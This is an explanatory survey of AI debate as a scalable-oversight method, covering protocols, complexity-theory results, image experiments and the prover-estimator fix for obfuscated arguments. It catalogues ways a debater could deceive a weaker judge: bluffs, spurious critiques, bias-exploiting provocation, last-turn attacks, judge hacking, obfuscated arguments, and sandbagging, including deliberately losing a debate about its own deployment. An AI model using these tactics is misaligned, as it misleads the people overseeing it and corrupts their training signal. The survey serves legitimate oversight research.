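# Strategic behaviour in AI debate: incentives, weak arguments and the limits of judges

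## How an AI debate works and what counts as a weak argument

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a judge. The judge decides who won, and that verdict is the debaters' training reward. The judge, a person or another AI model, is usually less capable or less informed than the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the procedure, and most later versions modify it.

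Debate addresses a problem with how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the outputs they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a person can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They cannot perform others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In the hardest tasks, the answer is too complicated for people to assess or contains a flaw too subtle for them to notice. Researchers call the general problem of supervising AI on such tasks scalable oversight. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but it might be mistaken, so somebody has to check its claim, and then check that check. In a debate,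 two systems with opposed interests continue this series of checks until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

### One debate, from question to reward

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

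Irving and colleagues illustrate this with someone asking where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. A judge who saw only Alice's answer would not know whether a better choice existed. Seeing both, the judge probably leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge had not considered this and now favours Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

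The debate does not stop when the judge feels sure. The judge in this story could have felt sure twice already, and both times was missing something. The debaters also have to keep defending their original answers. If Alice had answered Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should lose, because she would in effect have admitted that Bali beats Alaska. Each debater picks the reply it thinks most damaging rather than listing every consideration (the beaches, the mild Alaskan summer, the fact that it is February), so the exchange follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, where a beginner cannot tell whether a champion's opening move was good but can count the score at the end of a game between two champions.

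The judge needs instructions, and the 2018 paper suggests one as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Its rules also differ from those of competitive debating between people, where debaters lose marks for leaving an opponent's point unanswered. In the paper's version, a debater wins by showing a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments, however good the rest sounded.

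All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, then under optimal play, where each debater uses the best possible strategy against the other, both should do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat whether the claim holds in any real setting as an empirical question, though they also prove a theorem about how hard a question an idealised judge could settle through debate.

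The proposed way to approach optimal play is self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go programs. Copies of one model argue both sides and learn from the result. The two sides are about equally strong, and whenever one improves, the other faces a harder opponent. Since people cannot judge every debate that training requires, another model can learn to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, the system can give its answer without holding a debate.

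### What varies between designs

In the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, the debaters choose their own answers and may even give the same one. Irving and colleagues count this freedom as a safety feature, since the rules do not require either debater to deceive. Many experiments instead use assigned-side debate, in which the experimenter gives one debater the correct answer to defend and the other an incorrect one, whatever either believes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) both use this design. Assigning sides makes it easy to measure whether the truth has an advantage, because every debate has one true side and one false side. But one debater is told to argue for a falsehood, so the debate reveals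 little about whether it would have chosen to. Carro and colleagues also had to require each debater to keep its reasoning consistent with its side, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift into defending the same position in different words.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses a halfway arrangement called "open debate", in which one debater defends the answer it would have given if asked directly and its opponent defends the other.

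The vacation debate has two rival answers, but a debate can also concern just one. In this form, a proposer offers a solution, a critic attacks or assesses it, and the judge decides whether it is right. This suits mathematics and programming, where the critic can examine a worked solution. The critic's reward then matters a lot. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the judge model votes eight times, and if six votes favour the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One version of the critic's prompt asked it to confirm correct solutions, but the critic still received more if it persuaded the judge they were wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) instead lets the critic agree or disagree, and both debaters can win or both can lose, so the game is not zero-sum.

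Turn order matters because the debater who speaks last can make weak arguments that the opponent has no chance to answer. This is called the last-mover advantage. When turns are sequential, the second speaker has already read the first speaker's argument, whereas with simultaneous turns neither debater sees what the other is writing in that round. Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous turns to avoid favouring the second speaker. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously and then took turns. Irving and colleagues suggest holding the debate twice, with the order reversed the second time. A proposer and critic cannot easily open simultaneously, because the critic needs something to criticise, and the critic also speaks last unless the rules add a rebuttal.

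The debate proposal is ultimately about human judgment, but model judges are far cheaper. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models. Experimenters also have to make the judge weaker than the debaters. Michael and colleagues did this by hiding information. Their debaters, who were people standing in for AI systems, had read a science-fiction story, while the judge saw only the arguments and short verified quotations. Kenton and colleagues in 2024 also ran tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw but was often a less capable model. A judge who cannot read the story may benefit simply because the debaters bring out the relevant passage, whereas a judge who already has all the facts needs help with the reasoning. In either case, a debater might win by exploiting the judge's errors without being right, which researchers call judge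 hacking.

Finally, researchers can run debates without training the models for them. They prompt finished models to debate a question, have a judge decide, and leave the models unchanged. This takes less time and computing power, but the debaters argue as their earlier training disposed them to, and rewards for winning might have made them argue quite differently. Best-of-N sampling approximates the effect of such rewards with less computation than training. The experimenter samples N arguments from the debater and submits only the one that a scoring model, standing in for the judge, rates most persuasive. Khan and colleagues used up to 16 samples per argument. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used four and had the debater model choose among them. Like training, best-of-N favours whatever persuades, but it can only select from arguments that the model was already likely to produce.

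Multi-agent debate, analysed in *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), is a different technique with almost the same name. Several models answer a question independently, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. A majority vote typically settles the final answer. There is no separate judge to persuade and no reward for beating anyone, so results from these discussions provide little evidence about how a debater behaves when its reward depends on a verdict.

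### What experimenters compare and measure

Experiments usually compare debate with a judge answering alone or with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single AI system (or person) argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions, but nobody opposes it. The experimenter gives the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which raters cannot tell true from false and so reward whatever sounds true. They doubled the consultant's length limit so that the judge would have as much to read per round as in a debate.

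Standard consultancy may be too easy for debate to beat, since a real assistant would not argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024 and added open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it believes. Elasky and colleagues made a version of it their main baseline. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, made the comparison stricter in a different way. In their "double consultancy", the judge reads the cases for both answers together, but each case is written without seeing the other. If debate still does better than double consultancy, the rebuttals must be helping the judge.

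Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict matches the truth. Khan and colleagues compute it from debates between two copies of the same model, so that a difference in skill does not decide the result. For consultancy, they average over two runs, one in which the consultant defends the right answer and one in which it defends the wrong answer. Judge accuracy differs from what a debater is rewarded for, which is winning. A debater's win rate is how often the judge sides with that debater, rightly or wrongly.

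Proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is correct, and it can change independently of judge accuracy. Suppose a proposer solves 80 problems out of 100, and a critic's alarming objections lead the judge to reject all 20 wrong solutions and half of the correct ones. Proposer accuracy is 80%, but judge accuracy is only 60%, because the judge is right about the 20 wrong solutions and 40 of the correct ones. If developers discard the debate after training and keep only the proposer's answers, users will get correct answers 80% of the time, although a judge that errs this often is a poor source of reward for further training. Proposer accuracy has no meaning in assigned-side debates, since the experimenter picked the answers.

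Accuracy can also overstate how well a judge tells correct solutions from incorrect ones. With the same proposer, whose solutions are correct 80% of the time, a judge that accepted every solution would score 80%. Elasky and colleagues therefore report a score that gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

### Four kinds of deliberately weak argument

An argument is deliberately weak if the debater knows it is flawed, or could have made a better one, and offers it anyway. Honest mistakes do not count. It is hard to say what a language model "knows". In the 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues took a model's answer to a direct question as the answer it believes. That is a reasonable proxy for the model's view of the question, but not for its view of each argument. Deliberately weak arguments also involve at least four kinds of behaviour, which call for different remedies.

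The most familiar kind of weak argument is the bluff, a bad argument that the debater hopes the judge will accept. For example, Bob knows that the passport office has suspended its expedited service, but tells the judge that the service takes two weeks. A spurious critique is a bluff against a correct answer, in which the critic alleges a flaw that does not exist.

A debater can also make a deliberately weak argument early and save its attack for later. For example, a critic says in its first turn that the Alaska plan looks sound, then says in its last turn, when Alice can no longer reply, that the plan is hopeless. The early concession does the critic little harm if the judge mostly remembers the ending, and it gives Alice nothing to rebut while she still can. The first turn is deliberately weak because the critic was holding the attack back, whether or not the attack is true.

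A debater can also influence the judge through provocation. Bob says that only someone who disliked their own family would take them to Alaska. This is worthless as an argument about vacations, but it can help Bob even if nobody accepts it as one, provided it irritates or embarrasses the judge into siding with him. Politer tactics can have a similar effect. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes four styles designed to exploit biases in judgment: fixing the judge's attention on whatever came first, padding, needless jargon and logical fallacies. A debater can use some of these without saying anything false.

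In the remaining case, the debater argues badly because it is not trying to win. BlueDot Impact's *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?* gives the example of two models debating whether a lab should deploy them, where the one arguing "no" agrees to lose on purpose. Deliberately performing below one's ability is called sandbagging. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is concerned with exploration hacking, a form of sandbagging in which a model avoids certain strong counterarguments during training so that they are never reinforced. Better rules or a better judge might remove the reward for bluffing, but a debater that loses on purpose has already given up the reward for something else. Buhl and colleagues therefore want both a sound debate game and separate evidence that the model is not passing up reward it could have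 had.

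## Mathematical results on when honest argument wins

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proved versions of the claim that lying is a losing strategy in debate, for idealised debaters and judges. They used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory they take to solve. Nobody can prove the claim for real models arguing in front of real people. Other researchers have since weakened some of the assumptions in the 2018 proofs, and have also found kinds of question on which the honest side loses.

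### How a weak judge can settle a huge question

For the proof, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. This is the usual way to formalise "feasible". On its own, such a program can settle the questions in a class called P. If one debater can give it evidence to check, it can settle the questions in NP, the class whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check, even if they are hard to find.

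Adding an opponent lets the judge settle harder questions, such as whether any claim survives every possible reply, and each extra turn adds another layer of reply. If the number of turns may grow with the length of the question, then for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in a debate gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who wins a game of Go, with a limit on the number of moves, if both sides play perfectly. Complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

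Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2^100. The judge can't test all of the roughly 10^30 numbers in that range. Alice states a total and how many of those primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, since two correct counts would add up to a correct total. Bob names the half he says is wrong, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue. After 100 halvings the range contains a single number, and Alice is committed to a claim about whether it is prime. The judge only has to add and subtract counts along the way and then test that one number.

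If Alice's total is false, at least one of its parts must also be false, so Bob can follow the error down to a claim the judge can check. If her total is true and she keeps answering correctly, every path Bob could take ends at a true statement. The judge can therefore examine one path instead of the whole tree of claims, as long as Bob chooses the path.

Bob has to count the primes himself to know which half is wrong, so the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the designer can choose a judge to fit the problem and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They also point out that the halving trick fails for simulations with random noise, because Alice could pick the noise so that every step looks plausible but the outcome is extremely improbable.

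If the debaters are as powerful as the proof assumes, the judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse a procedure in which Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge reads only Bob's pointer and that step. For a computation of a million elementary logical operations, the judge reads about 23 bits, 20 to learn which operation Bob means and three to check it. They prove that anything an efficient debate can settle can be settled this way, with the amount the judge reads growing only logarithmically with the size of the computation.

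A 1992 theorem shows that a polynomial-time judge can check any claim in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted system. But that method requires a full mathematical description of the computation, and we have no such description of human judgment. We can only ask people for their verdicts. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that adding a second debater gets around this problem. They object that debate requires assuming that the two systems are equally able, that they have the right incentives and that one of them is truthful. They prove that one system is enough in some cases, for example when the conclusion would survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgments. The judge can then spot-check a few of those judgments.

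The prime-counting debate also shows why a debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's points. One false sub-count is enough to refute the total, so the judge can ignore the rest. If Bob had to answer everything Alice said, the debate would branch again and would no longer save work.

Many real arguments instead combine several pieces of weak evidence. A doctor may diagnose an illness from five symptoms that each only hint at it. Showing that one symptom has another explanation weakens the case a little, but under a strict one-point rule it would defeat a sound diagnosis. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters should state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that only experiments can show whether such debates work.

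### Misleading a judge with true facts

In the prime-counting debate, the dishonest side has to say something false. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, instead study a model in which debaters can mislead the judge only by choosing which facts to reveal. In their "feature debate", the world is a list of facts, or features, and the question concerns some function of them. Each debater announces an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time. They never misstate a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. The judge begins with accurate probabilities and updates them perfectly, but hears only a fixed number of features from each side. Each debater is rewarded for announcing an answer closer to the judge's final belief than its opponent's.

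In one example, the debate is about whether most of five features, each either 1 or 0, are 1. The features are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the answer is yes. Before the debate, the judge thinks each feature is equally likely to be 1 or 0. The honest debater reveals 1s, and the opponent reveals 0s.

| Features each side may reveal | What the judge has seen | Judge's probability that the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
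| 0 | nothing | 50% |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 100% |

If each side reveals one feature, the two cancel out and the outcome depends on the three still unknown. If each reveals two, the outcome depends on the last one. The false side runs out of 0s to show only when each side has three turns. It must then either reveal the remaining 1 or use its turn on something irrelevant.

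The shorter debates leave the judge undecided and also reward the wrong answer. Debaters in the model can answer with probabilities, and since the judge ends at 50%, a debater who answered "fifty-fifty" beats one who correctly answered "certainly yes", even though everything the judge heard was true.

Kovařík and Carey prove that truth wins if each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant features, because either one can then lay out all the facts alone. In the example, five turns each guarantee success, though three happen to be enough. If debaters have even one turn fewer than the number of relevant features, the optimal answer to some questions is as wrong as possible in the worst case, and for other questions it is off by half the scale on average.

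Debate is unfair to the honest debater when the true answer depends on many conditions all holding. Suppose the question is whether ten conditions all hold, and they do. The honest debater has to demonstrate all ten, while the opponent only has to talk about something else. If the honest debater has demonstrated five, a judge who gives each of the other five an independent 50% chance puts the probability of the true answer at 1 in 32.

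Other questions are unstable. If the question is whether the number of 1s is odd or even, a single hidden feature can reverse the answer, so the judge learns nothing about the answer until it sees the last feature. If the judge expects most features to be 0, however, it becomes confident after every turn and changes its answer whenever a debater reveals another 1.

A dishonest debater can also stall by raising a problem that looks fatal but has an equally surprising remedy. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal the remedy. One example is the passport objection in the vacation debate, which is answered by the expedited service. If each objection takes several facts to answer, a few objections can use up all the honest debater's turns.

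The failure with the ten conditions is worse than the one with an odd-or-even question, because the judge ends up confident and wrong. A judge who ends at 50% on an odd-or-even question has at least learned that the debate was too short to settle it. Irving and colleagues write that "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous," and they want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission.

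Kovařík and Carey show that, in the model, if two optimal debaters give different answers, whoever argues second gains an amount equal to the difference between the answers. They conclude that if swapping the order of speaking changes the rewards a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth well.

They also find cases in which a debate gets close to the truth before all the facts have been revealed. When the pieces of evidence are independent given the answer, as the pros and cons of a car roughly are, their strengths add up. Each side presents its strongest points, speaking order makes no difference and there is a single best answer to announce. The remaining error depends on the imbalance in the evidence that neither side had time to present. A truth that rests on many small points can therefore do badly in a short debate against a falsehood with a few large ones. Debates also converge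 early when features matter less and less down the list. In one version, where each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature and each feature has half the weight of the one before, 25 turns per side reduce the error to at most about 1/32 of the answer's possible range.

Feature debates need so many turns partly because the debaters cannot summarise. Alice's count of the primes in half the range is a claim about an enormous number of facts, and she has to stand by it when Bob asks for details. Kovařík and Carey leave such claims out of their model, although they consider them critical to the success of debate. Their negative results therefore apply best to debates made up of separate quotations or data points. However, the model assumes a perfectly rational judge with accurate expectations, and its failures could become routine with a biased judge.

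### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the assumption that the honest debater can do computations no real debater could, such as counting 10^30 numbers. In its protocols, arguing honestly takes only a little more computation than solving the problem, on the order of T log T steps for a problem of T steps. The honest debater has the advantage even if its opponent has unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments needed does not grow with the length of the problem.

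One of their examples is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions say to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, and people will differ on which studies those are. One debater carries out the review and predicts, for each study, what fraction of people would call it flawed. If the other debater thinks a prediction is wrong, it stops the debate and human raters vote on that study alone. The first debater wins if the vote is close enough to its prediction. This procedure puts the earlier suggestion about stating one's confidence into practice.

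Small errors in these predictions could add up over a long argument, so the theorem also requires that the conclusion not be too sensitive to them. If shifting every human response rate by one percentage point could shift the probability of the conclusion by up to K points, the number of human judgments grows with the square of K. The protocol therefore saves effort only if K is small compared with the square root of the number of steps. The honest side wins at least 60% of single debates, and repeating the debate raises this figure.

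The theorem also assumes that there is a written argument of manageable length that people could check in full if they had the time, and that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately. Its most important assumption is that typical human judgment is the standard of truth. Averaging can smooth out disagreement among raters, but if most of them share a mistake, the mistake counts as correct. In slides presenting the work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, since debaters may exploit questions that people systematically get wrong. They also list obfuscated arguments, where even the liar may not know where the flaw is.

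The newest of these results, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), also concerns sensitivity. It begins with a claim that counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a topic support it. Alice says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he will find one that doesn't support the claim at least a quarter of the time. If Alice instead lists only 50 papers, a single mistake could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the paper's new rules, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is this fragile.

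Bob now only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the parts of the argument, and no longer has to know which part is false. But an honest Alice cannot rely on a narrow majority either, even a real one. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable where each part depends on fuzzy human judgment.

Within these limits, honesty is a dominant strategy on each individual question, meaning that it is best whatever the other debater does. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) had earlier covered the same class of problems with a weaker guarantee. It showed only that every dishonest strategy has some reply that beats it, and only on average over questions.

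A strategy can be dominant and still have only a small advantage in any one debate. If each paper needs an argument of the same kind to support it, and so on for five levels, Bob's guaranteed chance of catching a lie falls to (1/4)^5, or 1 in 1,024. Running the debate thousands of times makes up for this, and still takes much less work than checking about 9.5 billion endpoints. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol does substantially better if it can obtain only human judgments, and not information about how people reach them.

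### Testing the theory on images

Irving and colleagues also tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, where the task was simple enough for a computer to play almost optimally. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Both debaters saw the full image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could not misreport. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. A search program, rather than trained models, chose the debaters' moves by trying out 10,000 continuations against the actual judge.

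| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side's win rate if the liar need not commit | Honest side's win rate if the liar commits to a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to one wrong digit accounted for more than two thirds of the improvement with four pixels and about half of it with six. Without that rule, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so it could switch from one wrong digit to another as pixels were revealed. With the rule, the program tried all nine wrong digits and counted the liar's best result, so the liar did not have to guess which digit would work best.

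When the dishonest debater still won, it had usually claimed that some other digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because their rules let debaters reveal only pixels with ink. To prove that a 5 is not an 8, the honest debater would have needed to show a blank pixel where an 8 has ink.

Random pixels are an easy baseline to beat, though. One honest helper choosing informative pixels might have improved the judge's accuracy just as much, so the experiment could not show that the opponent contributed anything. A 2026 repeat added consultancy as a comparison. The judge saw 4 squares from a grid of 36. The consultant picked the answer and the squares that would make the judge most confident, while in debate an opponent chose half the squares. The repeat used digits, clothing and small colour photographs, plus an altered version of each set with the simplest statistical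 cues removed. It also varied how hard the consultant and debaters optimised by having them choose at random from a shorter or longer list of their best options.

Against a judge trained only on random squares, more optimisation made consultancy worse. On the altered digits, the consultant's own answer was right 94.7% of the time when the consultant chose squares at random, but only 72.0% when it optimised fully. Proposer accuracy in debate was still about 93% under full optimisation. With both methods fully optimised, debate beat consultancy on all six image sets, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points.

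This result is weaker evidence for debate than it first appears, because averaging the judge's opinion over every possible choice of four squares, which involves no strategy, came within three points of debate's best result on each image set. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping the proposer away from unusual combinations of squares that fooled the judge. That is useful protection against judge hacking, but it falls short of the benefit described in the PSPACE theorem, where debate lets the judge reach answers it could not otherwise reach.

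When the judge learned from the debates or consultancies it was judging, debate's advantage disappeared. With a judge that could see the proposer's answer, consultancy reached 94.4% on the ordinary digits. Two-turn debates reached 93.3% to 94.1%, and four-turn debates reached only 88% to 89%.

The repeat also exposed a problem with letting both debaters choose the same answer. Under one scoring rule they often did, and their rewards were then equal whatever happened next, so neither had a reason to reveal useful squares. When the judge could see only the squares, its accuracy fell to about 58%, no better than with random squares, even though the proposer's answer was right about 94% of the time in two-turn debates.

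Images may be a poor test of the benefits of debate. A judge can learn quite a lot about a picture from four random squares, but can rarely answer a question about a book's plot from four random lines. The debaters in these experiments also presented only evidence, not arguments. A judge that lacks time to reason as well as information might gain more from debaters who do some of the reasoning for it.

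### From optimal play to trained models

Even a theorem about optimal play does not establish how trained debaters will behave. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters close to optimal play would sometimes miss an argument but would not deliberately mislead the judge. They admitted that this was "far from a solid argument".

Training might also fail to converge. In one scenario, both debaters become honest and, with no more lies to catch, lose the ability to expose them. One debater then returns to lying and wins for a while. Training against a mixture of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles. Li and colleagues argue that dominant strategies should be easier to train towards, because they are best whatever the opponent does. Their result is purely mathematical, so it does not show how large that benefit would be for a language model.

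The theorems are even less informative about deliberately weak arguments. Once Alice has given a false count of the primes, she will lose to a perfect Bob whatever she does next, so the theory gives her no reason to choose between conceding, bluffing and arguing badly on purpose. A debater assigned the false side is in roughly this position from the start.

Against an imperfect opponent or judge, those moves are no longer equal. A bluff that Bob fails to notice wins the debate, and training reinforces it. Irving and colleagues compare this to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight, which lowers the expected final score but raises the chance of winning. A losing debater might gamble on a subtle argument that could turn out to be important, or on a lie. Both are rational if only winning counts. They suggest having the judge award graded scores instead, so that a gamble which usually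 backfires would lower the debater's expected score. But the judge would then have to say how much better one side was, not just which side won.

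## Arguments a judge cannot check

In the prime-counting debate, Bob can trace Alice's false total down to a single number because he has counted the primes himself. Real debaters have limited computing power and may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. A debater can exploit this by splitting a false claim into many plausible steps. The result, which researchers call an obfuscated argument, contains an error that neither the judge nor the opponent can locate, and often the debater who wrote it can't either.

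*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses an example from arithmetic. Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can learn from quick tests that the number has factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them on an ordinary computer. Alice takes all the numbers up to the square root, where the smaller factor must lie, divides them into 100 ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Exactly one of her 100 claims is false. Bob knows this, but if Alice keeps subdividing whichever range he picks, he would have to factor the number to keep picking the range that contains the factor.

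### One false step in a hundred

Suppose Alice makes a 100-step argument with one false step, and the rules let Bob challenge one step, which the judge then checks properly. Bob can't tell which step is false, so he has to guess, and he picks the false one 1% of the time. Alice wins the other 99 debates out of 100, and each win looks deserved because the step Bob challenged was true. If the debate is repeated, Bob needs about 300 random challenges to have a 95% chance of exposing the error, which is more work than checking all 100 steps.

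Alice can also tell the judge that every step is 99% likely to be true. She is right, but her conclusion needs all 100 steps to hold. If errors in different steps were independent, the conclusion would have a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%. Here they are not independent, because exactly one step is false, so the conclusion is certainly false. If the only uncertainty were an assumption shared by all the steps, with a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion would be 99% likely. The same figure for each step is therefore compatible with any probability from 0% to 99% for the conclusion. To narrow that range, the judge has to know how the possible errors are related. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that debate may not work for alignment research done by AI systems, partly because existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

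A judge who distrusts all long arguments will also distrust sound ones, because some true claims need 100 steps. A dishonest Bob can say about these claims what an honest Bob would say about a false one, that there must be a mistake somewhere although he can't find it. Suppose the judge thinks an argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one hidden false step, and starts checking steps at random.

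| Steps checked, all found true | Probability that the whole argument is sound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 50.3% |
| 50 | 66.7% |
| 90 | 90.9% |
| 99 | 99.0% |

A judge who either accepts every such argument or rejects every one is right half the time. To do much better, the judge has to check most of the steps, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

Obfuscated arguments are fairly easy to construct. To defend a false claim, Alice can pick a statement that nobody in the debate can settle, and argue both that the statement is true and that her claim follows from it. Her first point is wrong if the statement is false, and her second is wrong if it is true, but Alice doesn't need to know which. She can then defend each point by splitting it in a similar way. With some care, seven rounds of splitting produce 128 steps, only one of which is false.

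Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after she and other researchers tested debate by having people argue about physics questions. The argument about prime numbers looks suspicious, since a list of supposedly empty ranges is little more than the original claim repeated 100 times. In the physics debates, however, the honest and dishonest arguments looked much alike. An expert's real reason for believing an answer may be long experience with similar problems, so to convince a layperson the expert has to build a longer argument out of simpler steps. Michael and colleagues concluded more generally that debate may never converge on the truth if dishonest arguments of this kind are easy to make and hard to tell from legitimate complicated ones.

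A debater who makes an obfuscated argument knows that the conclusion is false but may sincerely believe that any given step is probably true. A judge who could detect every statement the debater knew to be false would object to the conclusion but find nothing wrong with the steps.

### Prover-estimator debate

One way around the problem is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues did in their 2023 protocols. *Avoiding Obfuscation* keeps the original idea of following one path through a much larger argument, but no longer asks Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits claims into parts. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

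1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. Alice can win a small opening reward, and the more Bob's probability favours her answer, the better her chance of getting it.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into parts.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts. He can also say how they are related, for example that exactly one of them is false.
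4. The rules work out what Bob's new probabilities imply about the claim and compare this with the probability he gave before. If the two differ, Alice gains if she named the direction of the error correctly and loses if she got it backwards.
5. Alice chooses one part, and the debate returns to step 2 with that part as the new claim.
6. Once a part is simple enough, a person judges it. Alice again gains or loses according to how far off Bob's probability was and whether she named the right direction.

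The debate between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. The stakes rise each round, so if Alice is honest and falls behind early, she can more than recover when Bob eventually contradicts himself or a person contradicts him.

In the argument with 100 steps, one of them false, Bob gives the conclusion a probability of 0% and each step a probability of 99%, and adds that exactly one step is false. These figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4 of the protocol. She then has to pick a step of the argument and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she says "too low", she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining case, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. Under the old rules Alice won if nobody could find the error, but under these rules she earns nothing on average, because she knows nothing that would improve on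 Bob's probabilities.

Now suppose that all 100 steps are true and Bob gives the same figures. Alice can safely say that 99% is too low, and the person judging the step will agree with her. But she gains only 0.01, even though Bob denied a true conclusion. Whether this discourages him depends on how fast the stakes rise, which the designers set according to how fragile an argument they are willing to allow.

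The number ρ (rho) measures how fragile an argument is. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing, however the errors are related. If a claim needs support from a majority of papers and two thirds support it, ρ is about 4. If a conclusion needs all 100 steps to be correct, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion changes. The stakes in each round are ρ times those in the round before.

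The protocol's reward formulas give the following expected rewards for an honest Alice defending a true claim, when the debate involves a single split.

| Alice's argument | ρ set in the rules | Her reward if Bob is honest | Her reward if Bob denies the claim as cheaply as he can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 100 steps, all needed | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.01 |
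| 100 steps, all needed | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, so he wants her reward to be low. With the 99 papers, he loses four times as much by denying the truth as by admitting it, but with the 100 steps and the same rules, he loses less by lying. Raising ρ to 100 makes honesty his best choice again, but it shrinks Alice's reward for being right to one ten-thousandth. Training would need a very large number of debates to detect such a small signal.

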